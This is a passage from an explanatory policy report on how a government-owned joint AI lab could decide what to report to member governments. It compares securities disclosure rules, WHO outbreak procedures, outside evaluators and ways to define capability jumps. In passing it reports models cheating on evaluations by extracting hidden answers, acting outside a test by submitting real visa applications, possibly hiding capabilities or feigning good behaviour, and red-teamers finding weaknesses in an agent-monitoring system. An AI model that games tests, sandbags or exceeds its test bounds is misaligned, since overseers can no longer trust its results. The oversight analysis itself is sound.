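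- The error affects compliance with a regulation or contract. A result might be slightly below the level at which the charter requires a pause.
- The error increases managers' pay. The director's bonus might depend on releasing the model on time.

The staff also wanted companies to consider errors both separately and together. Suppose a model beats its forecast by 12 points in hacking, 13 in persuasion and 11 in biology, and each subject has a threshold of 15. No single result would require a notice, but together they suggest that the model has become more capable in general. Schwab and colleagues noted that existing AI reporting rules fail to count related minor incidents together, and the same approach would help with those.

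The bulletin is staff guidance, not a formal Commission rule, but it has lasted. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts who spoke to an SEC advisory committee in the bulletin's twenty-fifth year, including Lynn Turner, the bulletin's chief architect, thought it had fared well. However, judgement can favour management as well as investors. When SEC staff have questioned companies about accounting errors, managers have often argued that errors well above 5 per cent were immaterial, and the staff have generally deferred to them.

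### Form 8-K combines a list with judgement

The court cases mostly concern misleading statements. The duty to report events promptly comes largely from Form 8-K, a notice that American public companies file with the SEC and that anyone can read. The SEC expanded the form in 2004 and shortened the usual deadline to four business days. The form is a numbered list of events, but some items leave much more to management's judgement than others.

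| Item | Event | Who decides that it is reportable |
|---|---|---|
| 4.01 | The company's auditor resigns or the company dismisses it | Nobody needs to; the fact is enough |
| 5.02 | A director or one of certain senior officers leaves | Nobody needs to; the fact is enough |
| 1.01 | The company signs a material agreement outside its ordinary business | Management judges whether the agreement is material |
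| 2.06 | An asset has lost a material part of its value | The board or authorised officers conclude that the company must record the loss |
| 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident | The company determines that the incident is material |
| 8.01 | Any other event the company considers important | Management; filing is voluntary |

The SEC made a plain fact the trigger where it could and left the decision to the company where an event's importance depends on its circumstances. The last item resembles the residual clause discussed for a fixed list but is optional, so management can leave an unlisted event unreported without breaching the form's rules.

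Item 1.05 is the closest precedent for reporting an AI incident. Most companies have had to comply with it since December 2023. A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material, rather than of discovering it. If a company discovers an intrusion on Monday and decides on Wednesday that it is material, it must file by the following Tuesday. If it takes five weeks to decide, the filing is due five weeks and four business days after discovery. The only limit on the time it takes to decide is that it must do so "without unreasonable delay", which is another standard that requires judgement.

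This design was sensible because a company may not know what intruders took on the day it discovers the intrusion, and an early filing could be wrong. The SEC also decided that, for Item 1.05 and several other items that call for quick judgements, failing to file on time does not by itself count as securities fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still penalise the company for breaking its reporting duties.

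A company can also postpone a filing for reasons of national security or public safety, but only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk and tells the SEC so in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days, then up to another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases up to a further 60. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. The telecoms company AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied customers' call records. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and again in June, and AT&T filed its notice on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the theft.

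A joint lab would have less need for such a provision, because its notices would be confidential, whereas an 8-K is public. Deciding who should grant the delay would also be harder. If the host country's attorney general could grant it, one member government could keep information from the others.

### The European alternative

European law imposes a broader duty. Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the price of the company's securities. Article 17 sets no fixed list of events and no four-day deadline. The company may delay publication on its own responsibility if it meets three conditions. In the original version, these were that immediate disclosure was likely to harm the company's legitimate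 interests, that the delay was unlikely to mislead the public, and that the company could keep the information secret. A company that delays publication must tell the regulator afterwards.

European judges have also treated uncertainty differently from American ones. *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012) concerned when the carmaker should have disclosed that its chief executive was planning to leave early. The EU's Court of Justice held that information about a future event counts as precise if there is a realistic prospect that the event will occur, and that a large potential effect on the share price does not lower the required probability. Under the *Basic* test, by contrast, a very large magnitude can make up for a low probability. The American approach suits a joint lab better because the dangers that most concern governments are often unlikely.

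Two amendments to Article 17 have applied since 5 June 2026. First, companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a protracted process, such as a long merger negotiation. They must publish the final event and keep the earlier steps confidential until then. Second, a company that delays disclosure no longer has to show that the delay is unlikely to mislead the public. Instead, the information it withholds must not conflict with its latest public statement on the same matter.

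The first amendment spares companies from announcing deals that later collapse, but a joint lab should not copy it for capability jumps. Training a frontier model is a protracted process, and a worrying score halfway through is an intermediate step. If management had to report only the final result, governments would not learn of the danger until the model was finished. The second amendment is more useful because it suggests a trigger that others can check. A notice could be compulsory whenever new evidence contradicts something management has told the council, and anyone with both the evidence and the earlier statement could check whether they conflict.

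### What managers do with their discretion

Investors seem to care about the events the SEC chose to list. Lerman and Livnat (2010), in *The New Form 8-K Disclosures*, studied how markets responded after the SEC expanded the list in 2004. For every category of event, old and new, they found unusual trading volume and price movements around both the event and the filing. In some categories prices continued to drift afterwards, which suggests that investors needed time to work out what the news meant. This is some evidence against the claim that a list drawn up in advance will mostly capture trivial events, although corporate events are far more familiar than AI failures.

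Research also suggests that managers choose when to file within the time allowed. Niessner (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure Timing and Insider Trading*, found that managers tended to release bad news when investors were paying less attention, and linked this timing to insiders' trades. Segal and Segal (2016), in *Are Managers Strategic in Reporting Non-Earnings News?*, examined a large set of filings about matters other than profits and found signs that managers timed bad news for periods of low attention and strategically bundled news items. These patterns are averages over many companies and do not prove a motive in any one case. They occurred under a short, fixed deadline, so a deadline alone does not remove the incentive to choose a quiet moment. In a joint lab, the equivalent would be sending a notice on the eve of a long holiday or placing it deep in a routine report.

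Insiders can also profit from a few days' delay. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) examined more than 15,000 filings in which company insiders had traded between the event and the notice. Their trades beat the market by about 0.4 per cent on average, and when they bought shares on the open market, they were right about the direction of the news more often than chance would explain. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2020 to restrict such trading, but it did not become law. The staff of a lab owned by governments would have no shares in it to trade, but if the lab contracted its development work to listed companies, as Forethought suggests, those companies' employees might have shares to trade. Management could also use the delay for other purposes, such as finishing a training run before anyone objected.

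The most direct evidence on leaving classification to management comes from withheld cyberattacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that American companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month when the attack came to light, share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent for disclosed attacks and about 3.6 per cent for withheld ones. The paper concluded that managers had tended to disclose the milder attacks and hide the worse ones. It estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already saw about a 40 per cent chance that one had occurred, which fits economic models of strategic silence.

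There are other possible reasons for the fivefold difference. Outsiders are more likely to discover serious attacks, so the withheld attacks in the sample may be worse than those that remain hidden. Investors may also have punished the concealment itself. Even so, the finding is troubling for a joint lab, because investors can pick up hints from customers, journalists and security researchers, while member governments would have few such sources inside a secret project. Their suspicion might therefore rarely come close to 40 per cent.

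All those attacks came before Item 1.05. The first filings under the new item show a different problem, with companies reporting incidents that they had not found to be material. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that a state-backed group had read the emails of some of its senior leaders, but said that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. Other companies filed similar notices. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of corporate filings, asked companies to report such incidents under the voluntary Item 8.01 instead, because investors might otherwise misread an Item 1.05 filing. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures by 48 companies from roughly the first year. About three quarters came within eight days of discovery, and fewer than one in ten described a material impact.

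So some companies reported early and in doubtful cases, in keeping with *TSC*. But the filings don't record how many incidents companies examined and decided not to report. Eight days from discovery to filing is fast, though that figure covers only companies that filed and leaves out any that spent two months concluding that an attack was immaterial.

### What a joint lab would lack

Companies that stretch the meaning of materiality face several pressures that a charter would not create just by using the same words. One is the share price. *Basic* is known as much for its treatment of prices as for its merger test, and *The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013) traces two separate definitions of materiality to the case. The Court allowed investors to presume that a public falsehood had affected the market price on which they relied. If the price falls sharply when the truth comes out, that is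 evidence that the market considered the missing fact important. Amir and colleagues could compare disclosed and withheld attacks only because every company in their sample had a share price. If governments learned that a lab had withheld a test result, they would have no such measure of the harm the silence had done them.

Investors can also sue over management's disclosure decisions, and in *Basic* the Supreme Court called this right an essential tool for enforcing the securities laws. Thousands of shareholders can join one case, and their lawyers can demand internal emails. Member governments could not bring such a case against the lab unless the founding treaty created a tribunal and gave it access to the lab's records. Damages can compensate an investor who sold at too low a price, but they would be a poor remedy for member governments, because the money would come from an institution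 they fund and could not retrieve stolen weights.

Companies also have a regulator with the staff to investigate them and the power to issue subpoenas and fines. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies a total of about $7 million for playing down intrusions linked to the hack of the software maker SolarWinds. One of them, Unisys, had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. The companies that filed early and cautiously under Item 1.05 knew that the SEC might examine their decisions. A lab director would have less reason to be cautious if nobody examined the director's decisions.

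The meaning of the standard would also be less settled. Investors have different tastes for risk, but they all want to know what their shares are worth. Member governments have no such common interest. A model that is unusually good at finding faults in one country's banking software may be urgent news for that country and a minor matter for the rest. If the charter referred to "a reasonable member government", management would have to decide which government that meant. Drafters could require a notice whenever an event would be important to any one member, though this would mean more notices for everyone.

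Finally, judges have spent decades explaining materiality in published opinions, so a company's lawyer can compare a new event with many old ones. A joint lab would begin with no past decisions. Its notices would be confidential and perhaps infrequent, and there would normally be no record outside the lab of management's decisions not to send one. Without such a record, a new director would have little guidance except a predecessor's habits. The charter could require management to record each decision not to notify, with reasons, and to send the member governments a secret digest of these decisions every year.

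## The case for giving the decision to someone outside the lab

A yearly digest of withheld notices would show the governments how management had used its discretion, but only afterwards. A more drastic remedy is to take classification away from management, on the principle that whoever stands to lose from a notice should not decide whether it is due.

### Who pays for a notice

Management bears most of the burden of a notice, while most of the benefit goes to the governments, which gain time to prepare. Suppose a director expects a notice to interrupt work for three weeks and sees a one in ten chance of being caught without one. The director then has reason to stay silent unless the penalty for being caught would be worse than thirty weeks of interruption. Governments would hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty on a lab they fund.

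This matters even if the director is honest. Early evidence of a danger is usually ambiguous, and someone who would lose by reporting it has a reason to order another test first. The American companies that disclosed their milder cyberattacks and withheld the worse ones behaved much as one would expect given this incentive. A fixed list of triggers reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because management still runs the tests, decides whether a result is valid and applies any residual clause.

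An outside evaluator is likely to err in the other direction and report too much, because they lose nothing by a false alarm but would take the blame for missing a real danger. Supporters of outside classification accept this because governments can ignore a notice they did not need but cannot respond to a danger they never hear about.

To bring in outsiders, the governments could adopt a decision procedure that any trained person can apply, appoint an independent evaluator with its own duty to report, or set up a clearing house that accepts reports from anyone.

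### The procedure for disease outbreaks

The best-tested decision procedure comes from public health. The International Health Regulations bind almost every country to report certain events to the World Health Organization (WHO). *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) explains that the older version covered only three diseases. The 2005 revision extended the duty to any event that may constitute an international emergency, whatever its cause. Annex 2 sets out how officials should recognise such an event, and *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier and colleagues, 2007) summarises its questions. The other steps below come from WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

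1. Some diseases always count. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza.
2. For any other event of possible international concern, officials answer four questions: whether it seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of spreading to other countries, and whether those countries are likely enough to restrict travel or trade in response.
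3. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event.
4. If officials know too little to answer the questions, they should keep WHO informed and consult it anyway.
5. WHO may also act on reports from other sources. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows.
6. If the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO should tell other countries what it has learned, provided the risk is large enough to justify this.

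Amendments that took effect for most countries in September 2025 strengthened steps 4 and 6, replacing "may" with "should" in both.

The government that has the outbreak, which stands to lose trade and tourists, first decides whether to report it. But it reports only that an event *may* be an emergency, and WHO's Director-General decides whether it is one. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes through a procedure that involves a committee of experts. Because the four questions are public, anyone with the same facts can also check the government's answer. A lab's management would be in a similar position if the charter let an outside body ask about a rumour and demand a reply within a day.

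The 24-hour limit for notifying starts when the assessment is finished, so a slow assessment delays the notice, as with Form 8-K. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* describes the overall limit as 72 hours from detection, which leaves 48 hours for the assessment. A joint lab's charter should likewise limit the time for both assessment and notice.

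### How consistently officials classify the same event

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested whether officials who use Annex 2 reach the same answers (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, 2011). They sent ten short fictitious scenarios to the national offices that handle notifications, and 142 countries replied, 74 per cent of those invited. Seven international experts classified the same scenarios, and the researchers used their answer as the standard wherever at least five agreed. WHO paid for the study and employed two of its authors.

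The experts considered five of the events notifiable, including heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water and a pneumonia that was killing health workers. A median of 82 per cent of the national offices agreed with them on these events. For the four events the experts considered not notifiable, the median was 51 per cent, about what random guessing would produce. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

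Much of the disagreement came from words that Annex 2 leaves open to interpretation. Offices differed over whether a moderate rise in dengue fever was "serious", and over whether bacteria that resist every antibiotic are "unexpected" when resistance is growing everywhere. Haustein and colleagues thought that only numerical thresholds would produce full agreement on the dengue case. Nearly two thirds of the offices also broke the two-answer rule at least once. The offices found two or more criteria met in 71 per cent of assessments but called the event notifiable in only 66 per cent. Following the rule strictly would have produced more unnecessary notices without catching significantly more notifiable events.

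Ten scenarios are few, but a larger test gave similar results. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, had one investigator apply the four questions to 175 real outbreaks and other disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The procedure flagged 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of international concern, but also 80 of the 129 that they judged were not. The investigator's answers on seriousness matched the experts' only half the time, compared with 96 per cent for travel and trade restrictions. Both studies tested an earlier version of Annex 2, which the 2024 amendments changed (Opinio Juris, *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, 2024).

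Notifying had no real consequences in either exercise. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that, in practice, the national offices were not yet a major source of early information. They suggest that weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and political and economic considerations were to blame. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (2021), only 5 per cent of respondents admitted that they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, but one explained the decision as "maybe fear of its impact". Officials who lean towards reporting in an exercise may therefore hold back when a real notice would harm their country. This is consistent with the case for outside classification, although poor surveillance alone could also explain much of the lack of early information.

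### An AI version of the four questions

A joint lab could keep a short list of events that always require a notice, such as the theft of model weights, and assess all other events using four questions of its own. The table applies one possible set of questions to the visa applications and three invented events from earlier sections. A notice is required if the answer to any two questions is yes.

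| Event | Could it lead to serious harm? | Does it contradict a recorded forecast or instruction? | Has it reached anyone outside the lab? | Would a government have reason to change its defences? | Notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores 38 against a forecast of 30, and all eight extra break-ins are at power stations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model scores 52, but staff prove that the solutions leaked into its training data | No | Yes | No | No | No |
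| Model submits real visa applications during a test | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone steals a list of staff telephone numbers | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The questions catch the power-station result and the visa applications, which the fixed lists described earlier would miss. The public health studies suggest that the questions would fail in less clear-cut cases. Assessors would probably agree about a model that breaks into power stations but disagree about a modest gain in persuasion. The second question is less open to interpretation than the word "unexpected" because it refers to a written baseline. "Serious harm" also needs a more precise definition, for example one that gives a sum of money, a number of injuries and a page of classified examples.

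Adding assessors is less useful than it might seem. Suppose three people outside the lab classify each event separately, and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The next table uses Haustein and colleagues' medians for p, 0.82 for reportable events and 0.51 for other events.

| Rule for sending a notice | Reportable events reported | Other events reported unnecessarily |
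|---|---|---|
| One assessor says yes | 82% | 49% |
| At least two of three say yes | 91% | 49% |
| Any one of three says yes | 99% | 87% |

A majority vote helps with clear cases but hardly at all with borderline ones. Even with clear cases, the benefit would probably be smaller than in the table, because people trained on the same text tend to misread the same words. Clearer definitions would help more with borderline events than a larger panel would.

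### Evaluators with their own duty to report

Someone who sees the raw results still has to apply the procedure. Two American proposals would give that role to outside evaluators and require them to report dangers to the government whether or not the developer agrees.

Anthropic has privately shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours. The government could ask a judge to halt a model only if a disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, was foreseeable in the near term. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from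 its developer's control. If a joint lab's evaluators had to wait until a risk of that size was imminent, they would report too late, because member governments would want to hear about the power-station result well before then.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated July, provides for earlier warnings. The very largest developers would have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously. Between those reports, it would have seven days to send a supplemental one after concluding that:

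- its earlier finding that the developer was controlling catastrophic risks adequately no longer holds;
- the corrective actions it recommended would no longer be enough;
- something the developer told the government in response to an earlier assessment is no longer accurate.

New information, a material change to a model, or a new capability could each prompt such a conclusion. An imminent catastrophic risk would have to be referred to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict the model. Developers would separately have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents themselves, so the government would not depend on a single channel.

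The bill would also give a verification organisation with doubts about a model a reason to report them. The organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The threat to the licence matters more because the bill would shield these organisations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct. The bill's deadlines start when the organisation reaches a conclusion, so it could still delay by not reaching one, but it has less to gain from delay than management does.

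These remain proposals, but companies have begun to admit evaluators voluntarily. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress. The first step of his plan is to embed evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to independent evaluations under the voluntary White House Accord.

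Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying this out. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

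Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. The consultancy Accenture will also embed evaluators, who can report incidents, but in September ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quoted Anthropic as saying the details were "still being worked out".

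METR has gained a freedom to publish, which a joint lab would need to turn into a duty to notify. The charter could require the resident evaluator to write directly to every member government within 72 hours of concluding that an event is reportable. Management could attach its own view but could not hold the notice back.

### A clearing house for anyone's findings

Even a resident evaluator sees only one organisation. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system that would accept evidence from many sources. The system covers dual-use capabilities, which are skills of an AI model that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defend it. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers report a product flaw privately so that others can fix it before attackers learn of it.

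The system has three roles. Finders discover a capability. They include developers, contracted evaluators, government testers and independent researchers. A coordinator, ideally inside government, collects their reports, sorts them by urgency and passes on the important ones. Defenders then act. They may be government agencies, AI companies or others, such as DNA synthesis firms, which could screen their orders more carefully.

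One of the paper's invented scenarios closely resembles the 52 simulated break-ins. Partway through a training run, a developer finds that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then work with the developer to find and repair weaknesses in infrastructure. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, the state's attacks achieve little.

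The developer made the discovery itself in this story, so the story shows the value of prompt notice more than the value of outside finders. Outside finders don't need management's permission or a settled view of what is reportable. They hand over the evidence and the coordinator classifies it. In a joint lab, the coordinator could be a small office that answers to the council and takes reports from staff, partner institutions, the member governments' own AI institutes and outside researchers. The proposal's summary limits it to American companies, law and government, so the lab's charter would have to settle which country's secrecy rules apply to a finder abroad.

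Finders also need to know what is worth reporting. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The paper warns that vague definitions may lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, if they fear a report would fall outside the legal protections.

A clearing house would be weakest while a model is still secret, when hardly anyone outside the lab could learn anything about it. It could be more useful once the model's actions reach the outside world. The police in Philadelphia had the false homicide tip long before Anthropic detected it. But a clearing house would have heard of the tip sooner only if the police had suspected that a machine sent it and had known where to report it.

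### Access, skill and independence

Critics can object that outsiders know only what the lab shows them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Companies also have reasons to withhold the most important information. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

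This objection is strong against an evaluator who visits by invitation, but a charter can set the terms of access. The FRONTIER Act would entitle verification organisations to unredacted records, systems and staff as far as their work reasonably requires, and would require them to report any material limit on their access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) already does something similar by listing the non-public evidence behind its conclusions, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions. A joint lab could go further by sending every test result to the evaluator and management at the same time. Management could still avoid running a test, so the evaluator would need the right to order one.

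Outsiders may also lack the skill to interpret what they see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports Anthropic as saying that evaluators must be able to recognise when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be well behaved. Few people can do this, and most of them probably work for AI companies. But outsiders with good access have found problems that insiders missed. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

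Classification also takes practice. In Haustein and colleagues' survey, officials who used Annex 2 more often agreed more with the experts, although frequency of use and national income together explained only 15 per cent of the differences in scores. About 70 per cent of the respondents had used it less than once a month or not at all in the past year. A panel that met only when something went wrong would also get little practice. Full-time evaluators would get more, and could classify old cases when no new ones arose.

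The hardest objection to answer is that outside evaluators may depend on the companies they review for money and future work. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and an evaluator that embarrasses one company may not be invited again. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, but that companies have provided access and tokens (units of model use). Accenture has more at stake commercially because it helps businesses deploy AI, and it and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding evaluation capacity. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose which licensed organisation to hire.

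Anthropic likens its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits a joint lab better than it fits Anthropic, because the member governments could appoint and pay the evaluator. They could give it a separate budget and a single fixed term, so that management couldn't reward or dismiss it. The evaluator could also work only for the member governments. This would address Anthropic's reason for withholding model architecture from METR, which is that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak it.

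An evaluator that works only for the governments would depend on them instead. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could choose the evaluator by itself if the appointment counted as an ordinary decision. The smaller members would then rely on an inspector answerable to one government instead of a director with reasons to stay silent. The members could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of member governments, with one vote each, to approve the appointment, or by appointing a team from several countries whose members can each send a notice without the others' consent.

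## Can a capability jump or a surprising test result be defined in advance?

Even an evaluator trusted by every member would need a definition of a capability jump. The invented lab has so far defined one as a score at least 15 points above forecast. Drafters could instead use a fixed score or a rise in score since the last report. Each of the three definitions misses events that another would catch.

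### Three definitions compared

The table applies the definitions to the lab's test of 100 simulated break-ins.

| What happens | Score of 50 or more | Rise of 15 since the last report | 15 above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score goes from 10 to 35; forecast was 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score goes from 30 to 48; forecast was 47 | No | Yes | No |
| Score goes from 30 to 44; forecast was 28 | No | No | Yes |
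| Score climbs from 20 to 32, 44 and 56 over three more reports, as forecast | Yes, at 56 | No | No |
| Score goes from 97 to 99, as forecast, because the test has become too easy | Yes, as for earlier models | No | No |

A fixed score works as a trigger for a level of ability that would worry governments however the lab reached it. If 50 successes mean that a model could shut down a power grid, member governments will want to know even if everybody expected the result. But a model could more than triple its score in one step without reaching the threshold.

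A trigger based on the rise since the last report catches that step, but it misses a steady climb to the same dangerous level and also fires on ordinary progress. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of the leading models had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so a large rise between two reports may be expected.

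The lab can define a surprise as a test result far above its forecast. Such a result shows that staff understand their model less well than they thought, which is a reason for concern even if the score is still low. However, this definition does not cover a dangerous rise that staff predicted, and it gives management a reason to forecast high. In the second row, management does not have to send a notice because the forecast was 47. The lab should therefore send its forecasts to the member governments before training begins. If one model after another scores below forecast, the council can ask why the forecasts were so high.

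AI companies already make forecasts for future models. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of a METR summary, mentions that Anthropic showed METR its forecasts. METR has also compared new models with the existing trend. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called the result "on-trend". But the estimate's range was 75 to 350 minutes, so a model with twice the expected time horizon could also have been considered unsurprising.

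A charter could use a fixed score to define a dangerous level of capability and a forecast to define a surprising result. For tests that have no forecast, it would fall back on the rise in score since the last report.

### Tests that models outgrow

Any of these definitions can stop working within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported official scores of 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same conditions and 99.9 per cent under more favourable ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At Astra's launch, OpenAI claimed 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and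 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

Once models score near the maximum on a test, every new model passes a fixed threshold, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. The other two definitions can't trigger a notice at all, because a score of 97 can't rise by 15 points. A government that received no notice might conclude that progress had stopped.

The charter could require the lab to replace a test once any model passes 80 per cent. The lab would also have to run older models on the new test, because scores from different tests are not comparable. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January, it expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimates for the same models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. A lab that compared a new model's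 score on the revised test with an old model's score on the original might report a jump caused by the revision.

Harder tests take time to write. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The lab should therefore have to notify governments when it no longer has a working test for a listed danger.

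### How wide the forecast band should be

A forecast is rarely exactly right, so the rule needs a band around it. Suppose staff draw a 95 per cent band for each test, meaning that 19 results in 20 should fall inside if their understanding of the model is correct. The lab runs 40 independent tests on each model. The chance that at least one result falls outside its band by luck is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

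Governments would soon learn to ignore the notices if each model had an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm and produced two on average. A 99.9 per cent band lowers that chance to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4 per cent.

A wider band misses more real surprises. Suppose staff forecast a success rate of 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and their errors follow a bell curve. The 95 per cent band extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast, from 20.2 to 39.8 per cent. The 99.9 per cent band extends 3.29 standard deviations, from 13.5 to 46.5 per cent. If the model's true rate is 45 per cent, one and a half times the forecast, it counts as a surprise under the 95 per cent band but not under the 99.9 per cent band.

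A longer test reduces this trade-off. If a model's true success rate is 30 per cent, luck alone gives its score on 100 independent break-in attempts a standard deviation of about 4.6 points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100). Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so a total standard deviation of 5 points leaves room for only about 2 points of uncertainty about the model. With 400 attempts, luck contributes 2.3 points and the total falls to about 3. The 99.9 per cent band then runs from about 20 to 40 per cent, and a rate of 45 per cent lies well outside it.

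| Rule for sending a notice | Chance of a false alarm per model | Would 45% against a forecast of 30% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Any result outside its 95% band | 87% | Yes |
| Any result outside its 99.9% band | 4% | No |
| Any result outside its 99.9% band, with 400 tasks in each test | 4% | Yes |
| At least five of the 40 results outside their 95% bands | 5% | Only if four other results are also outside |

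The last rule works for a model that has become more capable in general. It would miss a model that had improved only at hacking, so a charter might use it alongside the third rule.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but they would not quite be. A model that is slightly better than expected at reasoning may beat several forecasts at once, so false alarms would cluster. A new lab would also have few past forecasts for estimating its typical error, and might draw its bands too narrowly at first. A result inside the band can still be important, for the same reason that the Supreme Court refused in *Matrixx* to make statistical significance decisive.

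Drafters should keep the lower limit of the forecast band, even though a capability jump would cross only the upper one. A score far below forecast may mean that the test is broken or that the model is hiding what it can do.

### One model, several scores

The rule also has to specify how the lab measures the score. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that presents a test to a model and passes on its actions. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In each case, the table places an invented threshold between the results, so the method determines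 whether the model crosses it.

| Measurement | Convention | Result | Threshold | Notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 62.7% | 80% | No |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 80% | Yes |
| Sol's time horizon | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 40 hours | No |
| Sol's time horizon | Attempts with cheating left out | 71 hours | 40 hours | Yes |
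| Sol's time horizon | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | 40 hours | Yes |

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the same day and considers both harnesses legitimate. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness.

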